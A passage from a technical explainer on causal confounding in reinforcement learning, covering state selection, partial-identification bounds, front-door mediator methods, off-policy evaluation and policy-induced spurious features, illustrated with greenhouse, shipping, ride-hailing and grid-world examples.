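The preprint gives a numerical version of the hockey example. Suppose a player is near the goal, and player and goalkeeper are each healthy half the time, independently of each other. The player shoots only when healthy, and a shot scores only if the player is healthy and the goalkeeper is not. Half of the recorded shots therefore score, and a healthy player can correctly use that rate to predict the chance of scoring on the next shot. A coach who does not know about injuries sees the same 50%, but if the coach orders every player near the goal to shoot, only 25%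 of shots will score. The error carries over into long-run values. For a policy that shoots half the time regardless of health, Schulte and Poupart calculate that the coach would value a position near the goal at 1/3, when its true value is 1/6.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the greenhouse operator bases watering on a barometer reading that the log omits, and air pressure affects the plants only through the weather. The learner cannot execute this policy, but it can still recover the effect of watering, because the only back-door path runs from watering through air pressure and weather to growth, and the recorded weather blocks it. Bareinboim and colleagues generalise this with a sequential back-door condition for policies. It applies to each action in turn, given the earlier actions and observations, in a graph where the new policy already controls the later actions.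 The condition holds whenever there are no unmeasured confounders in their strict sense, which requires the history to contain all recorded causes of each action and any remaining noise in the action to be independent of everything else. It also holds in some cases where a hidden variable affects both an action and an observed state.

The argument covers an online agent only if the agent conditions on everything that influenced its actions. If a controller explores by watering mostly in the sun but stores only its actions and the growth, it will get the same misleading 0.52 when it later learns from those records. The argument also doesn't cover an online system whose human supervisor sometimes overrides it, because the supervisor may react to things the system does not observe.

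When time steps are coarse, the recorded "state" can include an effect of the action. For example, a driver's own brake light may appear in the same step as the decision to brake. Schulte and Poupart exclude such states to simplify their proofs, but they note that their main conclusions do not depend on this exclusion.

A learner cannot detect confounding by checking whether the data have the Markov property. In the shop from the first section, both the existing records and the data an agent would collect by placing orders itself have the property, but only the agent's own data would show which order is best. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a second shop in which orders affect neither stock nor profit, yet its records have the same transition probabilities and average profits as the first shop's. They prove that every environment with this kind of graph has such a counterpart, so even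 with unlimited records, a learner cannot tell which of the two it is in without knowing how the data arose.

### Choosing a state for a sequence of decisions

In chess and benchmarks such as CartPole, the designers supply the state. A policy that acts on that state alone produces unconfounded data, so analysts don't have to choose what to adjust for. Outside simulators, they have to select the state from the recorded variables. Andersen and Zhao (2025), in *A Graphical Approach to State Variable Selection in Off-policy Learning*, give three graphical conditions for a valid selection.

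Write S_t for the state that the new policy will use for its decision A_t. Write N_{t+1} for the relevant news that arrives afterwards, which consists of the next reward and any newly observed variables that belong to the next state. The graph is that of the logged process, including the behaviour policy. The conditions are:

1. Nested states. S_t contains only variables from the previous state, the previous action and new observations. A variable that has left the state cannot return.
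2. Memorylessness. S_t separates N_{t+1} from all earlier states and actions that S_t leaves out.
3. Dynamic back-door. For every decision A_k, the state S_k blocks every back-door path from A_k to the news at every later time, and not only at the next step.

If positivity also holds, the log determines what any policy g that uses these states would achieve. The probability of a complete course of events under g is

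P(r_{T+1} | a_T, s_T) · Π_t g(a_t | s_t) · P(n_t | a_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

where t runs from 1 to T. Every factor except g comes from the log. This version assumes that each state includes the latest reward, a requirement that falls away if only one final reward matters.

Even in a memoryless process, where the past is irrelevant given the state, the dynamic back-door condition cannot always be reduced to checking each action against the new information that immediately follows it. Andersen and Zhao give a counterexample with two treatments. A hidden factor affects both the first treatment and the final outcome, and the state for the second decision includes the first treatment. The process is memoryless and each action passes the one-step check, yet the hidden factor makes it impossible to learn the value of any policy from the data. The one-step check is sufficient only if no state contains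 a past action.

They also recommend giving each state variable its own node in the graph instead of using one node for the whole state. Suppose the next state includes today's action, and an unrecorded factor influences that action. With a single state node, that factor has arrows into both today's action and the next state, so it looks like a hidden confounder even if it directly affects only the action.

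Researchers studying treatment regimes often keep the entire history as the state. This automatically satisfies the first two conditions, leaving only confounding to check. But the state then grows at every step, which is impractical for a decision that recurs every week for years.

### Container prices and the ship-capacity trap

Andersen and Zhao illustrate the conditions with a container shipping company. Each week it sets a price for a standard container on the next vessel, customers book, and revenue is price times bookings. In the simplest version, staff look at last week's price and bookings when they set the new price. Last week's price is then a sufficient state. Three changes to the graph show what can go wrong.

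| Change | State that fails | State that works |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hear by word of mouth about competitors' prices, which also affect bookings | every state | none |
| Customers compare the price with last week's, while staff ignore last week's price | the empty state | last week's price |
| Market trend affects capacity and bookings; port congestion affects capacity and price | last week's price and ship capacity | last week's price |

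The first change is ordinary hidden confounding. The second creates a longer memory, which a larger state can hold. In the third, the larger state is the mistake. Market trend and port congestion are both unrecorded, and they connect price and bookings by the path

price ← congestion → capacity ← market trend → bookings

Capacity is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked as long as nobody conditions on capacity.

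In a simplified version, one fair coin decides whether the market is strong and another decides whether the port is congested. The company charges a high price when the port is congested and a low price when it is clear. Capacity is high only when the market is strong and the port is clear. Over all weeks, the market is strong half the time at either price. Among weeks with low capacity, the market is still strong half the time when the price is high, because congestion alone makes capacity low. But when the price is low, the port is clear, so the market must be weak. A learner that compares prices at equal capacity will therefore attribute to the high price bookings that the strong market brought, and will underestimate how many customers a high price drives away.

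This example shows that the popular shortcut of adjusting for everything known before the decision can create bias. Capacity is known in advance and is not affected by the price. It also predicts bookings, so a feature-selection method that selects good predictors would tend to keep it. If the company also recorded port congestion, conditioning on both variables would be safe, because congestion would block the path that conditioning on capacity opens.

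Andersen and Zhao simulated the three cases and trained policies on the resulting data. They found that a policy trained on a state that fails the conditions can perform worse than the staff whose decisions it learned from.

### How much a bad state costs

A larger simulation is closer to the company's real problem. The company publishes one of three price levels two weeks before each departure and may change it a week later. Each vessel holds six containers. The simulated staff follow simple rules but set a price at random 15% of the time, which ensures positivity. Andersen and Zhao generated 100,000 episodes of 500 weeks each and applied policy iteration, a standard algorithm that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

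The basic state consists of the last initial price, the bookings it attracted and the two latest estimates of demand. It satisfies all three conditions only in the basic scenario.

| Scenario | Strength of the added effect | Revenue compared with staff, basic state | Revenue compared with staff, valid state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | none | +4.4% | +4.4% |
| Demand persists from week to week | 0.1 | +4.4% | not tested |
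| | 0.5 | +4.3% | not tested |
| | 0.9 | +0.1% | not tested |
| Customers and staff react to the last price update | 1 | −9.3% | +10.1% |
| | 2 | −15.0% | +25.7% |
| | 4 | −15.4% | +61.9% |
| Staff hear about competitors' prices | 1 | +9.7% | none exists |
| | 3 | −2.3% | none exists |
| | 5 | −3.4% | none exists |

For persistent demand, the strength is the probability that last week's demand carries over. Only the full history is a valid state here, because nobody observes demand directly. In the other two scenarios, the strength measures how much demand rises when the new price is lower than the price at the last update or a competitor's price. In the competitor scenario, the staff's information also becomes more reliable as the strength increases.

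The most harmful error, leaving the last price update out of the state, was also the easiest to correct. The update is a confounder when customers and staff both react to it, and it was already in the records. Adding it to the state turned a 15% loss into a 62% gain at the highest setting. Missing memory did less harm, gradually removing the benefit of learning but never making the policy perform worse than the staff.

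The exact percentages come from one simulated market with chosen parameters, so we should not read too much into them. The competitor scenario also shows that a policy can still do well when a condition is broken. At the lowest strength, the learned policy beat the staff by 9.7% although no valid state existed. But the company could not tell from the log alone whether the new policy would beat the staff or lose money.

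### When no set of variables is enough

If the operator's log contained neither the weather nor any substitute for it, no adjustment would recover the effect of watering. With some graphs, the learner could still recover the effect another way, for example by using a recorded mediator. Otherwise, it could at best calculate a range for the effect.

The operator watered on half of the days, and growth on those days was good with probability 0.76. The log cannot show how the plants would have grown on the other days if he had watered then too. That unknown probability lies somewhere between 0 and 1, so the probability of good growth under daily watering lies between 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38 and 0.38 + 0.5 = 0.88. The same reasoning gives 0.12 to 0.62 for never watering. After subtracting the cost, the expected rewards are:

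| | Naive estimate | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always water | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Never water | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the log which policy is better. A pessimistic learner chooses the policy with the higher lower bound, which guarantees a minimum reward but not the best choice. Here it never waters, which happens to be right. If the penalty for watering were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the lower bound for watering would rise to 0.18 and the learner would water every day, even though the true effect of 0.16 would still be smaller than the penalty.

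Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method, applies another kind of pessimism by lowering the estimated values of actions that are poorly represented in the data. This protects against a lack of data, which is a separate problem from confounding. The greenhouse log has plenty of watered days, so a penalty on rare actions would do little to correct the 0.52.

Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the upper bound instead. They consider a robot that will learn online but also has recordings from a demonstrator with better sensors. Whatever the demonstrator sensed and the robot cannot is a hidden confounder in the recordings. Their causal Bellman equation extends the simple bound to many time steps:

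V(s) = max_a [ P(a | s) · (R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]) + (1 − P(a | s)) · (b + γ max_{s′} V(s′)) ]

Here P(a | s) is how often the demonstrator chose action a in state s, R(s, a) is the average recorded reward, γ is the discount on future rewards and b is the largest possible reward. The equation uses the recorded outcome where the demonstrator took the action, and uses b and the best next state in the remaining cases. Juliani and colleagues prove that the solution is never below a state's true optimal value.

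Choosing actions directly from an optimistic bound would be dangerous, so the robot uses the bound only for potential-based reward shaping. At each step it receives an extra reward of γV(s′) − V(s), which encourages it to move towards states with high bounds. Over a whole run these extra rewards cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the shaping cannot change which policy is best, even if the bound is very loose. It can, however, speed up or slow down the search.

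The method needs approximations to handle continuous movements. Any exact action has probability zero, so the method uses a probability density instead. It also averages over the demonstrator's actions rather than maximising over all actions, and looks for the best nearby state rather than the best state anywhere. The theorem does not cover the resulting network, whose output may not be a true upper bound, but the argument that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged still applies.

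Juliani and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, four with walking or hopping robots and two with a robotic hand. They created 18 confounded versions by hiding one or more state variables from the robot. To choose which variables to hide, they used a conditional independence test to measure how much each one helped predict future reward, given the other observations and the action. All methods built on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control.

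| Method | Mean score relative to learning without recordings | Mean of the middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|
| No recordings | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaping with CQL values | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Shaping with a reward learned from demonstrations (T-REX) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Network with memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.88 |
| Shaping with the causal bound | 1.29 | 1.09 |

The robot without recordings lacks a sensor, but it learns only from its own actions, so by Schulte and Poupart's argument its data are not confounded. Shaping with CQL values did worse than this baseline on average, which suggests that the confounded recordings were harmful when the method did not account for the confounding. The causal bound improved on the baseline in 15 of the 18 versions, though many of the gains were small compared with the variation between runs. One of the clearest gains came from a one-legged hopping robot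 that could not sense the angle of its thigh. Its score rose from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,500 for a robot with every sensor.

The network with memory beat the causal bound in only six versions, but by a wide margin in several of them. When the hopping robot could not sense four of its angular velocities, the network with memory scored 3,468 and the causal bound scored 1,442. A likely reason is that a network can work out velocities from successive positions, and a variable that can be reconstructed is effectively no longer hidden. On the four-legged and two-legged walking robots, the network with memory did much worse than the one without. When the hopping robot's torso and joint angles were all hidden, every method failed, and the best score was 557.

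## Mediators: when conditioning on them hides an effect and when they recover it

When the operator's log contained neither the weather nor the lamp, the learner could only narrow the probability that daily watering would produce good growth to between 0.38 and 0.88. Suppose the log also records soil moisture after watering. Moisture is a mediator, so the back-door criterion rules out adjusting for it, but the learner can use it in a different way to recover the effect of watering exactly.

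### Over-adjustment

Over 1,000 typical days, a log without the weather looks like this:

| | Days | Days with good growth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watered, moist soil | 450 | 351 | 0.78 |
| Watered, dry soil | 50 | 29 | 0.58 |
| Not watered, moist soil | 50 | 21 | 0.42 |
| Not watered, dry soil | 450 | 99 | 0.22 |

An analyst who compares watered and unwatered days with the same soil moisture finds a gap of 0.36, whether the soil is moist or dry. The whole gap is bias from the hidden weather, because holding soil moisture fixed blocks the only path by which watering helps the plants. The same bias makes up 0.36 of the unadjusted difference of 0.52. A learner that mistook the 0.36 for the effect of watering would water every day, because it exceeds the cost of 0.3.

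This error is called over-adjustment, and recording the weather does not correct it. With both weather and moisture held fixed, the gap is zero and watering looks useless. If watering reduced the reward by only 0.1, it would be worth doing, but this learner would never water.

Conditioning on a variable that reflects the mediator also hides the effect, but only partly. Suppose the log contains the weather and a moisture gauge that is right 90% of the time. Adjusting for both gives an effect of 0.10 instead of 0.16.

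### The front-door formula

Judea Pearl's front-door criterion states when a mediator M can reveal the effect of an action A on an outcome Y despite a hidden confounder:

1. every directed path from A to Y passes through M;
2. no back-door path from A to M is open;
3. A blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

The effect then follows from recorded variables alone:

P(Y = y | do(A = a)) = Σ_m P(M = m | A = a) · Σ_a′ P(A = a′) · P(Y = y | M = m, A = a′)

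The formula combines two effects, and we can identify each one from the log. The effect of watering on soil needs no adjustment, because the only other path between them, A ← W → Y ← M, is blocked at the collider Y. Watered soil is moist with probability 0.9 and unwatered soil with probability 0.1.

The effect of soil on growth does need adjustment, because of the back-door path M ← A ← W → Y. The weather is hidden, but watering also lies on this path, and conditioning on watering blocks it. The inner sum is therefore an ordinary back-door adjustment with watering as the adjustment variable. The operator watered on half of the days, so

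P(Y = 1 | do(M = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.60

P(Y = 1 | do(M = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.40

The outer sum weights these two results by how often each action produces moist soil:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) = 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.58

P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0)) = 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.42

The difference is 0.16, the true effect. (The same two numbers appear in the log table by coincidence.) The effect is smaller than the cost of watering, so the learner correctly chooses not to water.

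The calculation depends on the 100 days when the soil did not match the action. If watering always produced moist soil and unwatered soil were always dry, there would be no such days, and the learner could not separate the soil's effect from the weather's. To be useful, a mediator must therefore vary even when the action is the same. With 1,000 days, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, compared with 0.03 for back-door adjustment with the weather recorded.

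### Which arrows break it

Small changes to the greenhouse can make the formula fail:

| Change | True effect | Front-door estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Watering also cools the leaves, which adds 0.1 to the probability of good growth | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Sun dries the soil | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| The log contains only the gauge that is right 90% of the time | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Cooling adds a direct arrow from watering to growth, and the formula misses that part of the effect. In the third row, soil is moist with probability 0.9 after watering and 0.3 without it on dull days, but 0.7 and 0.1 on sunny days. Here the weather affects both soil and growth, and it also opens a back-door path from watering to soil. So in a real greenhouse, the formula would probably need a record of temperature or sunshine as well. The gauge fails for a different reason, which is that the plants respond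 to the soil and not to the gauge, so part of the effect of watering bypasses the reading.

### Direct and indirect effects

The leaf-cooling example shows that an action can affect an outcome Y both through a mediator and by other paths. Mediation analysis separates these contributions. The natural indirect effect of changing an action from x to x′ is the expected change in Y if the action stays at x but the mediator takes the value it would have had under x′. The natural direct effect is the expected change in Y if the action moves to x′ but the mediator keeps the value it would have had under x.

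No experiment can produce such a day directly, because it would combine one action with the soil that would have followed another. With suitable causal graphs, however, the indirect effect has a simple formula. If nothing confounds action, mediator and outcome, it is

NIE = Σ_m E[Y | x, m] · [P(m | x′) − P(m | x)]

In the greenhouse with coin-toss watering, the indirect effect of watering on the reward is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the direct effect is the cost, −0.3. They add up to the total effect of −0.14, but such effects may not add up this way when the action changes how strongly the mediator affects the outcome.

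This is why the front-door calculation above used growth and accounted for the cost afterwards. Watering has a direct arrow into the reward, so if the formula were applied to the reward itself, it would return only the indirect effect of 0.16, and the learner would water every day.

### Evaluating a policy over many steps

Off-policy evaluation estimates the reward a target policy would produce, using data from a different behaviour policy. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (2020) studied confounded decision processes in which an agent combines such data with its own experience, and its models include a front-door condition at every step. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process*, used the same idea to estimate a policy's value with a margin of error.

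They assume the three front-door conditions hold at each step, given the current state, and they count both the reward and the next state as outcomes. They also assume memoryless confounding, meaning the hidden confounder at each step is independent of the past once the current state is known. A storm that lasted several steps without appearing in the state would violate this assumption.

Let Q(s, a′, m) be the expected discounted reward after a logged step with state s, action a′ and mediator m, if the target policy π chooses all later actions. Write P_b for the frequency of each action in the log. The value of a state is then

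V(s) = Σ_{a, a′, m} π(a | s) · P(m | s, a) · P_b(a′ | s) · Q(s, a′, m)

Two actions appear, as in the greenhouse example. The target policy's action a determines the mediator, and the logged action a′ is used only to adjust for the confounder.

The value can also come from reweighting the log. Each logged reward gets the weight

Σ_a π(a | s) P(m | s, a) / P(m | s, a_logged)

which compares how likely the mediator's value is under the target policy with how likely it was after the logged action. For a policy that always waters, both kinds of watered day in the greenhouse get a weight of 1. An unwatered day with moist soil gets 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and an unwatered day with dry soil gets 1/9. The weighted count of good days is 351 + 29 + 21 × 9 + 99 / 9 = 580 out of 1,000, or 0.58 again. Over many steps, a further weight corrects for how often the target policy would visit each state.

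COPE, the estimator of Shi and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It needs an accurate model of the mediator, and with one it converges to the true value if either the state weights are correct or both Q and the logged action frequencies are. In simulations with a hidden confounder, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Three standard estimators remained severely biased even with the mediator added to the state, so including the mediator as another state variable is not enough to remove the bias.

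The real application came from a ride-hailing company. When a customer enters a destination, the platform decides whether to offer a 20% coupon. Staff sometimes intervene because of storms or concerts that the data do not record. The mediator is the final discount, which depends on the coupon and on other promotions. The reward is the price paid after the discount, or zero if the customer does not book, so the coupon's cost also affects the reward through the mediator.

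The data covered one week of ride requests in one city. One policy gives coupons to half of customers at random, while the targeted policy gives them to 70% of customers where many drivers are idle and to 30% elsewhere. COPE estimated that the targeted policy was better by 0.63 (95% interval 0.03 to 1.23). Double reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes no hidden confounding, estimated the difference at −0.96 (95% interval −2.07 to 0.14).

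Shi and colleagues expected the targeted policy to do better, and they take this result as support for their method. The evidence is modest because nobody knows the true difference, COPE's interval barely excludes zero, and the two intervals overlap slightly.

### Learning a policy from confounded data

In *Pessimistic Causal Reinforcement Learning with Mediators for Confounded Offline Data*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), a different team from the designers of CDL, went on to search for the best policy. They keep the front-door and memoryless assumptions and also address the problem that the log may contain few examples of some actions, because the platform's automated policy usually picks the same action in the same state.

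Their basic algorithm, CAL, learns Q by repeated regression and picks the action with the highest front-door value. A rarely tried action can have the highest estimated value by chance because its estimate is noisy. Pessimistic methods normally prevent this by lowering the estimate of Q. This is difficult over many steps because each round's lower bound depends on the one before.

The front-door formula offers a shortcut. In the greenhouse, the values 0.60 and 0.40 for moist and dry soil are the same whichever action the learner considers, and the actions differ only in how often they produce moist soil. The pessimistic version, PESCAL, therefore lowers the mediator probabilities and chooses the action a that maximises

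Σ_{a′, m} [P(m | s, a) − Δ(s, a, m)] · P_b(a′ | s) · Q(s, a′, m)

where Q has first been shifted so that it is never negative. The margin Δ is 1.96 standard errors. For a mediator value with probability 0.9, the margin is 0.19 if the log contains ten examples of the action and 0.03 if it contains 500.

PESCAL needs the log to cover the best action in each state, but not every alternative. It still requires good coverage of the states that any candidate policy might visit. Wang and colleagues consider this plausible for ride-hailing, where policies typically change outcomes by only 0.5% to 2% and so lead to similar states.

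Wang and colleagues tested the algorithms on a small artificial problem and on a simulator fitted to ride-hailing data, with 50,000 recorded steps each. When the data covered all actions well, CAL and PESCAL earned about 8% more in the ride-hailing simulator than conservative Q-learning and the standard algorithm fitted Q-iteration. When the researchers deleted most examples of inferior actions, CAL and fitted Q-iteration got worse, while PESCAL performed about as well as before. With full coverage and no hidden confounder, all four methods performed similarly in the ride-hailing simulator.

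The simulator was built to satisfy the front-door conditions, so the 8% measures the method's gain when those conditions hold. It is not evidence that they hold in the company's logs. If the coupon also affected customers directly, PESCAL would maximise only the long-run indirect effect.

More recent work treats mediators as one option among several. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) lists them beside sensitivity analysis, which computes ranges of possible values, and instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only by influencing the action. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine confounded logs from several settings when no single log is sufficient. They use instruments and proxies, which are imperfect measurements related to the hidden confounder.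 The choice of method depends on what a log contains. Wang and colleagues used a mediator partly because their ride-hailing data had no instrument.

### Searching for a useful mediator

In all of these methods, a person has to name the mediator. Herlau and Larsen (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, let the agent find one. Their test environment, DoorKey, is a small grid in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before. If it knew that opening the door matters, it could practise that step separately.

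Single actions are too small to count as causes of such an event, so the treatment is the choice between two policies. Policy a simply tries to earn the reward. Policy b tries to make an event Z happen and then hands over to policy a. A neural network defines Z by giving each state a probability that the event occurs there. The network and policy b learn together to maximise the natural indirect effect of the policy choice on the final reward Y:

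NIE = (E[Y | Z = 1, a] − E[Y | Z = 0, a]) × (P(Z = 1 | b) − P(Z = 1 | a))

The product rules out two useless definitions of Z. If Z is the same as reaching the goal, both policies pursue the same thing, so the second factor is zero. If Z is easy to bring about but irrelevant to the goal, the first factor is zero. Both factors depend on whether Z occurs later in the episode, so Herlau and Larsen derived variants of the Bellman equation to estimate them.

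For comparison, they trained another network to define Z as whatever best separates successful from unsuccessful episodes.

| | Maximising the indirect effect | Predicting success |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when Z occurs | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Success rate when Z does not occur | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| How often policy b achieves Z | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Success rate of policy a | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Success rate of policy b | 0.30 | 0.24 |

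The event that maximised the indirect effect largely coincided with opening the door. The event that best predicted success was slightly better at separating good episodes from bad ones, but policy b could not learn to bring it about more often than policy a did.

The practical gain, from 0.24 to 0.30, is small, and with standard errors of 0.02 and 0.03 it could be partly chance. The first factor also compares episodes in which Z did and did not occur, and grids differ in difficulty. A key close to the starting point would make both opening the door and reaching the goal more likely, so its position would be a confounder. The method assumes a graph without such a common cause. It also finds nothing if policy a is already optimal. Herlau and Larsen accept this because an agent with no decisions left to improve doesn't need a simplified causal model.

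### Immediate and delayed effects

In a multi-step problem, an action can also affect later rewards. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) splits the difference in average reward between a new policy and a control policy into four effects. Two are immediate effects of today's action on today's reward, one direct and one through today's mediator. The other two are delayed effects of earlier actions, which change the current state either directly or through earlier mediators and so affect today's reward.

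The definitions switch from the control policy to the new policy in stages. For example, the immediate mediated effect keeps today's action under the control policy but draws today's mediator as if the new policy had acted. The delayed mediated effect does the same for all earlier days.

The greenhouse whose soil stays moist overnight gives a simple case. Watering every day earns 0.22 a day less than never watering:

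| Part | Daily watering compared with none |
|---|---|
| Immediate direct: the cost of watering | −0.300 |
| Immediate mediated: today's watering moistens today's soil | +0.016 |
| Delayed direct | 0 |
| Delayed mediated: earlier watering left the soil moist | +0.064 |

Four-fifths of the benefit is delayed. Under daily watering, the soil is usually moist already, so today's water adds little.

Ge and colleagues applied the method to the Intern Health Study, in which 1,565 medical interns reported their mood every day for six months. Each intern had a 0.75 probability each day of receiving an app notification, such as a reminder to take a break. The mediators were step count and hours of sleep, and the state was the previous day's mood.

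| Part | Effect on mood (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Immediate direct | −0.007 (0.007) |
| Immediate mediated | −0.000 (0.001) |
| Delayed direct | −0.085 (0.034) |
| Delayed mediated | −0.008 (0.004) |
| Total | −0.100 (0.041) |

The notifications lowered mood slightly, and nearly all of the harm was delayed, so an analysis of same-day effects would have missed it. Very little of the effect passed through exercise or sleep. The "direct" effect includes every route that the study did not measure. An earlier analysis had found that notifications lower the mood of interns who already feel good, as they usually did. A policy that used the previous day's mood had an estimated effect of +0.090, but this may be optimistic because Ge and colleagues derived the policy from the same study.

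The method assumes no hidden confounders. Randomising the notifications guarantees this for their total effect, but nobody randomised steps or sleep. A hard hospital shift could reduce both sleep and mood, which would distort the split between direct and mediated effects.

### How often a mediator qualifies

None of these papers measures how often real mediators meet the front-door conditions, and an agent cannot tell from a log alone whether a given mediator does. With the weather hidden, the greenhouse graph implies no conditional independence among watering, moisture and growth, so there is nothing to check with the independence tests that an agent could use to learn a graph.

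Shi and colleagues offer three candidate mediators. The ride-hailing discount is the most convincing, because software computes it and the platform records it. Customers see the final discount but usually not which promotion produced it, so the coupon is less likely to have a direct effect. But the argument fails if staff who withhold coupons during a storm also cut the other promotions.

In their policing example, the action is labelling a district as dangerous, the mediator is the number of police sent there and the outcome is the number of crimes discovered. They argue that available resources determine how many police are sent. But commanders may also respond to information missing from the data, and officers may search more actively in a district labelled dangerous. In the medical example, the treatment affects the patient through the dose, which depends on age, weight and clinical condition.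 The hidden confounder is the patient's attitude to treatment, which could also affect how much of the prescribed dose the patient takes.

The conditions seem most plausible when a machine sets the mediator from recorded inputs, and much less plausible when people or natural processes set it. The usual alternative is to assume no hidden confounding, which is no easier to verify. Bareinboim and colleagues say this assumption is hard to ascertain unless randomisation or a causal model implies it.

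A short experiment can at least expose large errors. In the greenhouse, deciding by coin toss whether to water each day for 100 days would estimate the effect with a standard error of about 0.10. That is precise enough to reject the unadjusted estimate of 0.52, but not to distinguish the correct value of 0.16 from the 0.06 that the formula gives with a faulty gauge.

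## Spurious features created by the agent's own policy or by an expert's behaviour

The dashboard lamp is a spurious feature because of how the greenhouse is wired, but behaviour can also create spurious features. An agent that always acts the same way creates regularities in its own experience, and an expert's habits create regularities in the demonstrations that an imitator learns from. A variable can then predict the reward or the right action very well until the behaviour changes.

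### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, use the term policy confounding for spurious features created by the agent's own policy. Their main example is a small grid called the Frozen T-Maze. A green or purple signal, visible only at the start, indicates which of two goals at the far end is the right one. The reward is +1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its location and can remember the signal.

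1. Early in training, the agent moves almost at random. It can reach any location after either signal, so it has to remember the signal to choose a goal.
2. The agent then finds the shortest routes. It moves up after a green signal and down after a purple one, and follows two paths that do not overlap.
3. Its location now reveals the signal. An agent on the upper path must have seen green, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time.
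4. The researchers add ice, which pushes the agent from one path to the other. An agent that relies on its location can no longer tell which goal is right.

The ice changes neither the signal nor the goals, and the agent could have taken the same detour during training. In the causal graph, the correct goal affects the signal, the signal affects the first move, and the first move affects all later locations. The correct goal also affects the reward, so it is the middle of a fork between location and reward. If the first move were random, the signal would not affect it, and the fork would no longer connect location and reward. Location is spurious only as a substitute for the signal. It also has a real effect on reward, because the agent has to stand on a goal to collect the reward.

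A policy can also make an irrelevant variable useful. In another example, the agent always starts in the same cell of a deterministic maze and can see a clock. Once it repeats the same moves in every episode, the time alone determines its position, so it can choose its moves by the clock.

### States that are minimal under one policy

Suau and colleagues define a state representation Φ as a selection of the state's variables. It is Markov if it satisfies the two conditions of bisimulation, and minimal if removing any of its variables would violate them.

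The definition can be relaxed for a particular policy π. A representation is π-Markov if the conditions hold for the states π visits and the actions it takes there. It is π-minimal if no variable can be removed without losing this property. For a policy that never moves, the π-minimal representation can be empty, because every step is the same.

| | Minimal representation | π-minimal under the best policy |
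|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze, after the first step | signal and location | location |
| Maze with a clock | location | location or time |
| Greenhouse with soil that stays moist overnight | weather and yesterday's soil | weather |

In the greenhouse, the best policy waters only if the previous day's soil was dry. Dry soil that is watered and moist soil that is left alone happen to have exactly the same probability, 0.9, of being moist the next day. Under this policy, yesterday's soil reading therefore does not help predict the reward, given the weather and the action. The controller still needs the reading to choose its action, but a model that only predicts the controller's records can do without it.

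The do-operator exposes the difference between the two kinds of representation. Suau and colleagues call Φ confounded by π if, for some state s, next state s′ and action a, at least one of these holds:

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

The left-hand sides cover only the states that the policy visits. The right-hand sides use do(Φ(s)), which sets the selected variables from outside, and include every state that shares their values. In the T-Maze, an agent that reaches the green goal under the best policy always earns 1, but an agent placed there earns either 1 or −1, depending on the signal. In the greenhouse, the controller's records show an expected reward of 0.28 for dull days without watering, but the true figure is 0.12 if yesterday's soil was dry.

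This test is stricter than an ordinary intervention, which would average over the signals, because the equality must hold for every state that shares the selected values.

Suau and colleagues' theorem links the definitions. If, for at least one state, a π-Markov representation needs only some of the variables in a minimal representation, then π confounds the π-Markov representation. Without confounding, the two conditions would hold for all states, visited or not, so the smaller representation would be Markov in the ordinary sense, which contradicts the minimality of the larger one. The theorem doesn't cover the clock, which is not part of the minimal representation, but the do-test still detects it because setting the clock forward does not move the agent.

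### Experiments with habits

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, using ten random seeds for each setting. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from data collected with its current policy. Deep Q-network (DQN) also learns from a replay buffer of experience collected with many earlier policies.

The experiments use two more grid worlds besides the T-Maze. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It sees only its location, and in the test it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent sees its row and column, but its best route never leaves the top row, so it can ignore which row it is in. The test forces it onto the bottom row.

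| Training method | Frozen T-Maze test | Key2Door test | Diversion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | gets worse late in training | gets worse late in training | gets worse late in training |
| PPO, with 20% of actions replaced by random ones | stays good | noise does not help | noise helps |
| DQN, buffer of 100,000 steps | optimal | optimal | optimal |
| DQN, buffer of 10,000 steps | gets worse | gets worse | gets worse |

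With PPO, the test score first rose with the training score and fell only when the agent settled on a route. To see why, the researchers swapped the remembered signal in the T-Maze and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, the agent had learned to use the signal near the goals, where it had a strong influence. By 100,000 steps, the agent had unlearned this, and the influence near the goals had disappeared, while the signal's influence on the first move had grown.

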